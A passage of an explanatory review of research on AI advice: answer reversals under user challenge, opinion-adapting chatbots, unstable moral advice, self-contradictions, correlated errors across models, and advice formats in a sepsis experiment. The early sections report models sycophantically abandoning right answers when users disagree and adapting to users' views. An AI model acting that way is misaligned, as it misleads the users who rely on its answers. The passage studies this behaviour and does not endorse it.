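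All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so their reversals were not random. They still lost accuracy, for the reason shown in the formula. GPT-4 started with 88 percent of its answers right. It changed 30 percent of its wrong answers and 10 percent of its right ones, a ratio of about three to one, but it needed almost eight to one to break even. Based on these averages, its accuracy would have fallen by nearly 6 points even if every changed wrong answer had become right, and the measured loss was 6.4 points.

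The wording of the challenge made a large difference.

| Challenge | Answers changed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 24% | 7 points |
| "Are you sure?" | 27% | 8 points |
| Disagreement from a user who claims a PhD in linguistics | 47% | 18 points |
| A report that the user's teacher called the answer wrong | 54% | 23 points |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 57% | 23 points |

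A plain "I don't think so" changed more answers than the same doubt from a user who claimed a doctorate, so the credentials seem to have added nothing, although Laban and colleagues read these results as confirming that claims of authority sway models. Disagreement mattered more than credentials. The models changed about half of their answers when the user disagreed, and about a quarter when the user only asked whether they were sure.

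Laban and colleagues cite education research finding that students who change exam answers after a second look usually gain marks. The models they tested lost accuracy when given a chance to reconsider, which suggests that few of their reversals came from finding a mistake. However, the researchers capped each reply at 200 tokens, so the models had little room to rework a problem. Further training on similar artificial conversations reduced one small model's loss of accuracy by 60 percent.

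### Disagreement and the answer the user supplies

A user who writes "No, it's Lyon" both disagrees and supplies an alternative answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation with different follow-up messages, keeping the first answer the same.

| Follow-up message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) | Final accuracy |
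|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again, and says to change only if sure | 0 | 5 | 57% |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 | 57% |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 12 | 71 | 30% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83% |
| Says the model is wrong and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 85% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 22% |
| Says the model is wrong and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 45% |

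Tran concludes that supplying an answer changes the model's response, but disagreeing with the model does not. The first claim is well supported. Stating the right answer without an accusation corrected 57 errors, and adding the accusation corrected only eight more. Twenty-seven everyday rewordings of the messages gave the same pattern. Most cases in which the model seems to abandon a right answer after being told that same answer are scoring errors.

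Disagreement without an alternative led the model to abandon 71 of its 119 right answers. Disagreement alone unsettles answers without improving them, while a supplied answer determines what replaces them. Surprisingly, a wrong answer did more damage on its own than when it came with an accusation.

Some models responded much more selectively. When the user stated the right answer, Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, corrected 50 errors and lost no right answers. When the user argued for a wrong answer, it lost only 8 right answers. Llama-3-8B corrected 48 errors and lost 56 right answers. Phi-4 came much closer to meeting the test for a justified reversal, since it mostly adopted suggestions only when they were true.

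These results suggest that asking again is a poor way to check an answer. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and change only if it was sure, it repeated the same wrong answer on 67 of its 81 errors and stayed right on 114 of the other 119 questions. Getting the same answer twice should therefore raise a user's confidence in it only from about 60 percent to 63 percent. Asking the same question in a new chat corrected none of the 81 errors. When Tran let the model abstain, it abstained on 94 percent of these errors but also on 62 percent of the answers it had got right both times.

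Such a model is thus easy to correct only for a user who already knows the right answer and doesn't need the advice. Retrieved documents can help if they contain the answer. Tran tested four models by inserting a single sentence, found by searching relevant documents, into the conversation. Sentences that contained the answer repaired 67 to 76 percent of persistent errors. Those that lacked it repaired at most 12 percent and made models abandon as many as 70 percent of their right answers. A system that reverses whenever new text arrives is therefore not responding to evidence, even if the text comes from a reputable source.

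Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence didn't show which of its reversals were good. When the user supplied the right answer, the model's accuracy rose by 25 points while its stated confidence fell by 15. Other models didn't show this drop in confidence. All the models Tran tested have between 3 and 32 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger systems that most people consult.

If a user objects without giving a reason, a system can keep its answer, restate its confidence and ask why the user disagrees. If the user then gives a different answer, the system needs to check it against a source other than the user's message, such as a tenancy agreement. Otherwise, asking only prompts the user to supply an answer for the system to copy.

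### How users see an advisor that adapts or opposes

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, studied how users react when an AI system moves towards their opinion. They had 224 Americans discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot always opened with benefits and concerns, then asked for the participant's view. An adaptive version then argued only for the participant's side, while a consistent version kept giving both sides. Each version either praised the participant or kept a neutral tone. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale.

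| Tone | Adapts to the participant | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Adapting made the flattering chatbot seem less authentic and the neutral one more authentic. Sun and Wang's analysis links authenticity to trust, and through this effect on authenticity, adapting lowered trust in the flattering chatbot and raised it in the neutral one. The evidence that authenticity affects trust is weaker than the evidence that adapting affects authenticity, because the researchers could randomly assign tone and stance but not how authentic the chatbot seemed. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the flattering version 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

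Some comments suggest why agreement without praise works. Several participants complained about a "yes man" when the chatbot praised them and agreed with them. But one man who had talked to the neutral, adaptive version mistook its sycophancy for a justified reversal. He thought it agreed because he was making good points, not because of its programming. A system could make that mistake less likely by naming what changed its answer, as in "You have a suitcase to check in, so take the 5:45 instead." If it can't name anything, it probably shouldn't change the answer.

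Sun and Wang compared a chatbot that adapted with a consistent one that held a balanced view throughout, so their experiment doesn't show how users react to an advisor that commits. They also couldn't measure accuracy, because the topic had no right answer.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 83 people, recruited as students, whether economic growth helps environmental protection. A chatbot built on GPT-3.5 then opposed everything they argued, supported everything they argued, or gave one argument for their view and one against it. Of those who met the opposing chatbot, 59 percent changed their stated opinion, compared with 31 percent for the balanced chatbot and 33 percent for the supportive one. Only the difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically significant, although the difference from the supportive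 one was almost as large.

Participants trusted the opposing chatbot least, even though they often described its reasoning as strong and it did the most to make them reconsider. A developer who chose between these chatbots by trust ratings would therefore reject the most influential one.

That doesn't make constant opposition good advice. Changing from "agree" to "not sure" counted as a change of opinion, and nobody could say whether the new opinions were better. A chatbot that always opposes the user lets the user determine its position, just as a sycophantic one does. It would argue against a true belief as readily as a false one, so the user can't tell from its disagreement whether the belief is true.

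### Opposite advice on the same question

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested ChatGPT's moral advice three weeks after its release in 2022 (*The moral authority of ChatGPT*, 2023). They asked it repeatedly whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, varying the wording. Its answers sometimes supported the sacrifice and sometimes opposed it. Because they both repeated and reworded the question, the changes may have come from the wording or from chance.

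They then showed people one of these answers before asking them to judge the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Among people who knew the advice came from ChatGPT, 63 percent approved of pushing the stranger after reading an argument for it, and 25 percent after reading an argument against it. The judgments of at least 38 in 100 of these people therefore depended on which answer they saw.

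Eighty percent of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments they thought they would have made on their own also leaned towards the advice they had read. People who don't notice an advisor's influence can't correct for it, and they are unlikely to rephrase their question to see whether the advice stays the same.

The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who could later identify both their advisor and its advice. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it, so the effect on users in general may be smaller.

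ChatGPT gave reasons for whichever side it took, and those reasons might explain its influence. In a follow-up with 1,269 people, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) removed the reasons from half the answers. They also told some participants that the advice came from an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows how many participants thought it right to push the stranger.

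| Named source | Reasons | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Included | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | Removed | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Included | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | Removed | 77% | 23% |

Removing the reasons made no detectable difference. This counts against Yaniv's proposal that people discount advice because they can't see the reasons for it, at least for a dilemma like this one. The arguments on both sides are short and familiar, so participants may have supplied the missing reasons themselves. A longer or less obvious argument might matter more. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it shows the gap between people given opposite recommendations but not how far each recommendation moved people from their own view.

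Krügel and colleagues suggest that people follow advice because it offers a way out of a painful choice, and then justify having followed it. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice attributed less moral authority to ChatGPT than others did to the moral advisor, but they rated the same text as more plausible. This fits the idea that they were looking for a way to justify listening to a chatbot.

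By the time of the follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley problem and no longer took a side. But training a system to recognise a famous question doesn't make its other answers stable. Developers can test stability by asking a system the same question in many wordings. For a factual question, the split between the answers is also useful. If a system answers "yes" to half of the wordings and "no" to the other half, a user who gets a firm "yes" can't tell that the system has no settled answer.

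### Contradictions within one answer

When an answer contradicts itself, the user gets a warning without having to ask a second question. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people work with ChatGPT and found that they treated contradictions as a sign of unreliability. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with responses from a fictional AI system called Theta.

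Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then listed populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. None of the twelve explanations for right answers contradicted itself.

Participants accepted wrong answers 83 percent of the time when the explanation was consistent, 70 percent when it contradicted itself, and about 73 percent when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore did little more than cancel the persuasive effect of having an explanation. Most participants still gave the wrong answer after reading a contradictory explanation, even though the responses were shorter than 180 words and the contradictions needed no special knowledge to spot.

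Users can also find contradictions between an answer and its sources. When responses had no explanations, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67 to 73 percent and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78 to 68 percent. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with the linked pages, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link.

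The three contradictory explanations all belonged to particular questions, so something else about those questions could have made people doubtful. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed this problem in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* by writing contradictions into both right and wrong answers. Their 604 participants agreed with 85 percent of consistent responses and 62 percent of contradictory ones. Participants who had first watched a short video presenting language models as machines were more suspicious, agreeing with 57 percent of the contradictory responses.

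In Chen and colleagues' experiment, contradictions were equally common in right and wrong answers, so they could not help anyone tell which answers were right. Contradictions are useful to users only if real systems contradict themselves more often when they are wrong. Theta's original explanations suggest that this happens, but there were too few of them to be sure.

If the pattern holds, developers could unintentionally do harm by training a system to write more coherent explanations. Unless its answers also become more accurate, the training removes one of the few signs of error that users can see for themselves.

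## When advisors disagree with one another

When two advisors contradict each other, at least one of them must be wrong, just as part of an answer that contradicts itself must be wrong. If one tells a tenant that the landlord must return the deposit and the other says the landlord may keep it, the tenant can tell that one of them is mistaken without knowing any law. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the advisors may both be right or may both have made the same mistake.

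### What a vote or an average is worth

Suppose several advisors answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right 70 percent of the time, they err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote then multiplies the odds of its answer by 70/30, and opposing votes cancel, so only the margin matters:

odds that the majority is right = (accuracy / error rate)^(majority votes − minority votes)

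A 3–2 split has a margin of one, so the majority is 70 percent likely to be right, the same as a single advisor. The majority in a 4–1 split is about 93 percent likely to be right, the same as three unanimous advisors, and a 5–0 vote is about 99 percent likely to be right.

With numerical estimates, the gap between two advisors also shows how large their errors are, but only the part of the errors they don't share. Let *s*² be each advisor's error variance and *r* the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error:

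expected squared gap = 2*s*²(1 − *r*)

Suppose two advisors estimate the distance between two towns, and each advisor's errors have a standard deviation of 50 kilometres. If their errors are independent, their estimates typically differ by 71 kilometres. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the estimates typically differ by only 32 kilometres. A judge who wrongly assumed the advisors were independent would conclude from that smaller gap that each is typically off by 22 kilometres, less than half the true figure.

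Shared errors also limit what averaging can do. The sum of *n* errors has a variance made up of *n* individual variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

error variance of the average = *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

Averaging the estimates of three independent advisors cuts the typical error from 50 kilometres to 29. If the advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging three estimates cuts it only to 47, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 45. Averaging just two independent advisors gives a typical error of 35 kilometres, which is lower than any number of advisors with that correlation can achieve.

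The same formula shows how many independent advisors a group is worth:

effective number of advisors = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The three advisors with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 1.15 independent ones, and a group with that correlation cannot be worth more than 1/*r*, or 1.25, however many advisors it includes.

### Several AI answers, few independent opinions

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model again but, as in Tran's tests, it often repeats its mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. In 77 percent of cases, at least 80 percent of the answers agreed. The most common answer was right in 52 percent of those cases, compared with 48 percent of all cases, so strong agreement was almost useless as a sign of accuracy.

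GPT-4.1 is an old model, and agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its most common answer was right 58 percent of the time overall and 72 percent of the time when agreement was high. The data came from 53 people in a graduate course, who wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model version. But Ding repeated part of the GPT-4.1 comparison with a fixed version and prompt and found the same overconfidence.

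A user can also ask models from different companies. Their mistakes vary more than those of one model asked repeatedly, but still overlap far more than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent for random choices. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they were from different companies.

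Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same among newer models. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better reply in each of 400 pairs where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right only 93 percent of the time. On a second dataset, the vote was right 68 percent of the time, below the models' average of 71 percent.

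Larger groups of models show a similar loss. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels.

| Group of AI systems | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
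| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |

The effective number measures how much averaging steadies the result. Hossain and colleagues point out that it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. The small open models at the bottom of the table are the most independent, but their majority vote was right only about 60 percent of the time on the 400 pairs.

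In Kohli's data, all nine models gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. The unanimous answers were therefore 90.9 percent accurate, whereas the figure would have been 99.99 percent if equally accurate models had made their errors independently. Some of the 29 may be defensible, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators often disagreed. Still, a user who saw nine AI systems agree would be unlikely to guess that about one such answer in eleven is wrong.

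Several of these studies also report that a vote does no better than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions and the best model on 90.5 percent. This comparison is harsh on voting, since a user can't know which model is best until someone has marked the answers. A more useful finding for a user is that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

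Voting helps when the advisors' errors differ enough. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) argues that combining models improves accuracy only as far as it makes their errors less correlated, and the *SynthAVE* group outperformed each of its members. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the effective number of independent models rose from 1.9 to 3.8, and the accuracy of the vote rose from 90.0 to 91.5 percent. But the three best models alone had reached 93.3 percent, so independence did not fully make up for weaker advisors.

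It is hard to tell from models' answers which models err independently. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of forecasts by 15 models, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors and separates it from the spread of the estimates. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether differences in the answers of 38 models predicted this kind of diversity. Pairs whose answers to open-ended prompts differed in meaning shared just as many errors on other tests as pairs whose answers were similar. Differences in the sequence of characters, measured with a file-compression program, predicted shared errors better. The most different pairs by this measure shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar ones, but an ordinary user could not see these differences.

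### How people read agreement

People tend to find agreement among advisors more reassuring than they should. Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) tested this in *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*. In the procedure, quoted in the blog post *Echo Chamber Confidence*, participants estimated the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt and rated their confidence. They then saw three advisors' opinions, could revise their estimates, rated their confidence again and bet on their accuracy.

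The researchers drew the three opinions independently in some cases and interdependently in others, where the opinions tended to agree. Their 2008 conference abstract reports that participants were more accurate with independent opinions but more confident with interdependent ones. Yaniv and colleagues suggest that people undervalue independent opinions that seem to conflict and put some trust even in a spurious consensus. The formula for the gap between two advisors shows why this is a mistake. Independent advisors differ more because they don't share their errors, which also makes their average more accurate.

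Yousif and colleagues (2019) found that people fail to distinguish a true consensus, in which separate sources agree, from a false one, in which several sources repeat the same original. This "illusion of consensus" appeared even right after participants had said that a true consensus was more believable, so knowing this doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the error. An AI system that writes "three sources confirm this" invites the same error if two of the three cite the third. The system could prevent it by tracing the claim back and saying that there is one source.

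Judges can also create a false consensus on their own. Yaniv and Milyavsky gave 170 students estimates of the dates of historical events from two, four or eight other students. The students gave weight to opinions near their own first estimate and largely ignored distant ones, which the researchers call egocentric trimming. Dropping outliers can improve accuracy, but only if the judge drops the opinions furthest from the group's consensus. A student whose own estimate was the outlier ignored the opinions that could have corrected it.

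This suggests that people would combine opinions better if they had none of their own to defend. In three studies, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) found that judges who saw other people's opinions before forming their own made more accurate estimates than judges who already had a view. They were also less confident in those estimates, so confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy. Users may therefore benefit from asking one or more AI systems before settling on an answer, provided the systems' errors differ.

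When advisors conflict, people using the confidence heuristic favour the more confident one, and Sniezek and Buckley found that judges relied more on that advisor. The heuristic works badly with two AI systems if the answers the first gives with "90 percent" confidence are correct no more often than those the second gives with "70 percent" confidence.

### Conflicting sources and vague sources

People dislike disagreement between sources more than imprecision within each source, even when the range and midpoint are the same. For example, travellers would rather read on two websites that airport security takes between 30 and 90 minutes than read 30 minutes on one and 90 on the other.

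Psychologists call this conflict aversion and distinguish it from ambiguity aversion, the dislike of vague information. Experiments comparing the two suggest two explanations. The first is that conflict makes people doubt that the sources are credible or trustworthy. The second is that it forces the judge to disagree with at least one source, whereas a judge whose sources are vague but consistent can accept both and only has to tolerate the uncertainty.

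The suspicion is partly reasonable. If both websites claim to be accurate to within ten minutes, at least one has overstated its precision, and the traveller has learned something about their calibration. Two sites that give a range of "30 to 90 minutes" may be perfectly calibrated. But sources can also avoid conflict by giving vague estimates that leave out useful information, and a reader who always prefers such sources rewards the vagueness.

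An AI advisor that reports "experts disagree" is one source describing a conflict among others. Users might take the report as useful information about the experts, or as a sign that the system couldn't work out the answer. The experiments on conflict aversion don't settle this, because their participants judged the conflicting sources, not a third party describing the conflict.

Gaertig and Simmons found that people penalise a hesitant manner more than uncertain content, which gives some reason to expect that wording matters. "I'm not sure, experts disagree on this" sounds like an admission of ignorance. "Two of the three guidelines advise against it, and the third relies on an older trial" is a definite claim about the evidence that the user can check, and it gives the margin and a reason for the split. "Experts disagree" alone could describe a 5–4 split or a 99–1 split, which call for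 very different decisions, and it leaves out whether the experts in the majority reached their view independently.

An experiment could test this by giving people the same evidence in three forms: a single range, a bare statement that experts disagree, and an account of who disagrees and why. Participants would have to rate the AI's competence separately from the experts', and the researchers would have to record whether participants' decisions improved. What an advisor should do when it lists several options of its own is a separate question.

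### Panels of one, three and five

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested how people use several AI advisors at once, with 348 participants from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each participant judged 50 profiles, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They answered, saw predictions and explanations from one, three or five "AIs", then answered again.

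The AIs were decision trees, simple models that make a prediction through a series of yes-or-no splits. All of them came from the same random forest, a collection of such trees, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 profiles, which kept the advisors equally accurate. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. This setup is quite different from consulting several chatbots.

Advice from three AIs led to higher accuracy than advice from one in two of the three tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6 to 73.7 percent in the income task, and median accuracy rose from 64 to 68 percent in the dating task. There was no clear effect on predictions of reoffending. Advice from five AIs was not significantly better than advice from one in any task, though the difference in the dating task was close to significant (p = 0.064). With only about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small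 benefit.

Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of gain from five trees to the confusion that conflicting advice causes. Shared errors may be as important. They cite Budescu and colleagues' finding that several advisors help most when their advice is uncorrelated. The published agreement rates imply that three trees were unanimous on roughly half to two thirds of the profiles, whereas three independent advisors with 70 percent accuracy would be unanimous on 37 percent. The trees' higher rate corresponds to error correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. At those correlations, three trees were equivalent to about 1.5 to 2 independent advisors and five to about 1.7 to 2.4, so the last two trees had little to add even for a judge who wasn't confused by conflicting advice.

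Unanimity had a much larger effect than the number of advisors. The table shows how often participants in the three-AI groups gave up their first answer when the majority contradicted it.

| Task | Majority right, 3–0 | Majority right, 2–1 | Majority wrong, 3–0 | Majority wrong, 2–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 79% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 58% | 25% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 68% | 35% |

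A unanimous panel made participants much more likely to accept its answer, whether right or wrong. In every row they followed wrong majorities about as often as right ones, so they seem to have responded to the number of votes and learned little from the explanations. Following the unanimous trees still helped for reoffending and dating, because those trees were right more often than the participants had been on their own.

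The profiles themselves may account for some of the difference, because the researchers didn't assign unanimity and the trees probably agreed more often on clearer profiles.

A single dissenter among three therefore reduced overreliance but increased underreliance. The evidence from panels of five is less clear. Depending on the task, participants who disagreed with the majority switched to its answer in 65 to 88 percent of cases when the vote was 5–0 and in 38 to 74 percent when it was 4–1. But their ability to keep a right answer against a wrong majority did not differ significantly between the two votes in any task.

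When five AIs split 3–2, participants switched in only 21 to 30 percent of cases. Advice no longer improved their accuracy, and their confidence fell in two of the three tasks. Some of this is reasonable, since a one-vote margin is weak evidence. However, advice did improve accuracy when the split was 2–1, which is also a one-vote margin. That favours Tsuchiya and Baba's explanation that five conflicting opinions are hard to process, unless a 3–2 split among such similar trees means the profile was harder to judge.

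Giving the three AIs names, photographs and a conversational tone made no difference to accuracy or reliance, so the effect of unanimity evidently doesn't require advisors who seem human.

### Quiz teams with two AI teammates

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed people using conflicting advice from real language models. Twenty-three experienced quiz players competed in nine teams. On the questions relevant here, a team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. The AI teammates ran on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

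Teams were right 43 percent of the time before they saw the AI answers and 82 percent afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59 percent of the time. Teams switched in 82 percent of cases when both AIs gave the same right answer, but in 45 percent when the AIs disagreed, even if one of them was right.

The paper also reports that teams who followed the AIs' agreement were right 100 percent of the time. This figure comes mostly from how the researchers selected cases. They counted only revised answers where the team's first answer or at least one AI answer was correct. A team that followed two agreeing AIs could therefore be wrong only if it gave up a right answer for their wrong one, and the appendix records no such case. The figure doesn't show how often two agreeing AIs were right.

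The text of the paper also states that teams abandoned right answers more than 10 percent of the time when the AIs agreed on a wrong one. This conflicts with the appendix, whose figures imply that teams gave up a right answer 11 times in all, each time when the two AIs disagreed. In eight of those cases, neither AI had backed the team's answer. The appendix also lists 998 chances for underreliance and 666 for overreliance. These can't overlap, yet they total 1,664, and the study recorded only 1,440 decisions. The small percentages are therefore best read as approximate.

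Its clearest warning comes from 31 cases in which the team was wrong, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other AI gave the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these cases (64.5 percent), which account for about half of all the right AI answers that teams failed to adopt. The sample is small, but the result fits the egocentric trimming that Yaniv and Milyavsky found, since one AI's agreement was often enough for a team to dismiss the AI that could have corrected it.

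Confidence scores were little help in settling such conflicts. Gor and colleagues found about 11 cases in which a team relied on stated confidence to choose between conflicting answers, and the team was right in six. Teams that used their own knowledge of the subject were right about 91 percent of the time, though they probably did so on questions they knew more about. Teams also got better with practice at picking the right AI when the AIs disagreed, going from 27 to 75 percent of cases over the tournament.

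Most users won't get that much practice or see the correct answers. A product that consults several models could measure, for the kind of question the user is asking, how often the models are right when they agree, and show that figure. A user would learn much more from "Our three models agree, and such answers are right 91 percent of the time" than from three ticks.

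## One recommendation or several options when some answers are better

A single AI system that has compared several answers can recommend the best one, list the best few, or only warn against the worst. When experts can score the answers, researchers can measure which format leads to better decisions. Choices that depend on the user's own values can't be scored this way and raise different problems.

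### What each format has in its favour

A single recommendation takes less effort to use than a list, and it gives users a clear position to test their own view against. If a user is about to choose B, a recommendation of A gives them a reason to look again, while a list of A, B and C lets them choose B without reconsidering.

A list of options reduces the risk that people anchor on a single answer that may be wrong. Experts anchor too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI system's advice an average weight of 0.51, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. That may be sensible if haste makes their own assessments worse, but it also means that a wrong suggestion has the most influence when they have the least time to check it. A list also makes it easier for users to apply what they know and the system doesn't, such as how a patient reacted to an earlier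 drug.

Suppose a system's first choice is the best answer 60 percent of the time, its second choice 20 percent and its third 10 percent. A user who always follows the recommendation is right 60 percent of the time. A list of all three contains the best answer 90 percent of the time, but the user still has to pick it out. For such a user, the list is better only if:

chance that the list contains the best answer × chance that the user then picks it > chance that the recommendation is best

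Here the user must pick the best answer from the list more than two thirds of the time, but a user who picks at random is right 30 percent of the time. The comparison changes if users question recommendations, as experts often do.

### The sepsis experiment

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared these formats among 228 critical care physicians in the United States. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors often have to support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels), or both.

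The AI system found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one and ranked treatments by the death rate among those who had received them. The researchers estimated from the records of 6,928 patients that its recommendations were better overall than the original doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in some complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. The experiment used six complex cases because guidelines already cover the simple ones, where AI advice has little to add.

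Each physician decided four to six cases, choosing among 14 to 16 treatments for each. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive advice in one of three forms. Physicians saw either the treatment with the lowest estimated death rate, two or three "options to consider" with low estimated death rates, or one to three "options to avoid" with the highest. Each physician got no advice on one randomly chosen case. Five sepsis specialists had already rated every treatment from 1 to 7 without seeing the AI's output. A decision counted as optimal if no other treatment for that patient had a higher rating.

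| Advice | Optimal decisions | Expected if physicians always followed the advice | Odds ratio against no advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% | 1.69 (p = 0.077) |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% | 1.08 (p = 0.98) |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% | 0.81 (p = 0.74) |

No format significantly beat unaided decisions. The only significant difference was between the recommendation and the options to avoid (p = 0.002). The recommendation's 8-point lead over the options to consider could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The researchers planned a sample only large enough to detect odds ratios of 1.8 or more, so they could easily have missed a real benefit of the size they observed.

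One supplementary analysis did find a benefit from recommendations, after also counting treatments rated 6 or 7 as good enough and adjusting for the quality of the advice in each case. Physicians given a recommendation did better than unaided physicians (p = 0.008) and than those given options to consider (p = 0.042). Without the adjustment, neither difference was significant. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment but weak evidence on its own.

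The gap between 56.3 and 31.8 percent is also less impressive than it looks. It arises mostly because physicians didn't take the advice, choosing the exact treatment the AI recommended in only 27 percent of cases. Unaided physicians already chose an optimal treatment 47 percent of the time, so the recommendation accounts for about 9 points.

### How physicians adapted poor advice

Sivaraman and colleagues partly attribute those 9 points to what they call advice adaptation, in which a physician moves towards the AI's plan without fully accepting it. They arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. A treatment was "adjacent" to the AI's if it matched on either fluids or vasopressors and was one step away on the other.

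When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose treatments adjacent to it 39 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for unaided physicians. When it was good, they did so 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for unaided physicians. The difference between these two shifts was highly significant, although the increase under poor advice was not significant by itself (p = 0.09). Adapting poor advice helped because adjacent treatments were far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

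One case concerned a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. Physicians who saw a recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely to choose to give fluid first and start a vasopressor only if she didn't respond. The AI could not have proposed this plan, because its model contained no conditional treatments.

The researchers conclude that physicians adapted selectively, according to the quality of the advice. But physicians might have produced much the same pattern by moving one step towards the AI's recommendation, as people compromise between two estimates of a distance, without recognising which advice was poor. In the cases with good advice, almost half of unaided physicians already chose a treatment adjacent to the recommended one, so one step would bring them to it. In the cases with poor advice, most started further away, and one step would bring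 them to an adjacent treatment. Physicians' shift towards the exact recommended treatment also did not differ significantly between good and poor advice.

Compromise works when the best answer lies between the two opinions. The experiment's six cases are too few to show how often that is true of sepsis treatment. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result.

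Physicians adapted less when the AI gave them a list. Those with options to consider chose a listed treatment 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for unaided physicians. When the list was poor, the share rose from 2 to 18 percent, so some physicians chose treatments that almost nobody would have chosen alone. Warnings could also mislead physicians, since the share who chose a good treatment fell from 16 to 4 percent when the AI advised against it.

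Physicians' comments suggest why the single recommendation may have worked better. Seven wrote that the AI made them think harder about the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Some who saw several options found them confusing, and one complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". Twenty-three of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. The numbers are small but consistent with the argument that people can test their own plans more easily against a definite proposal.

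### What people want from an advisor

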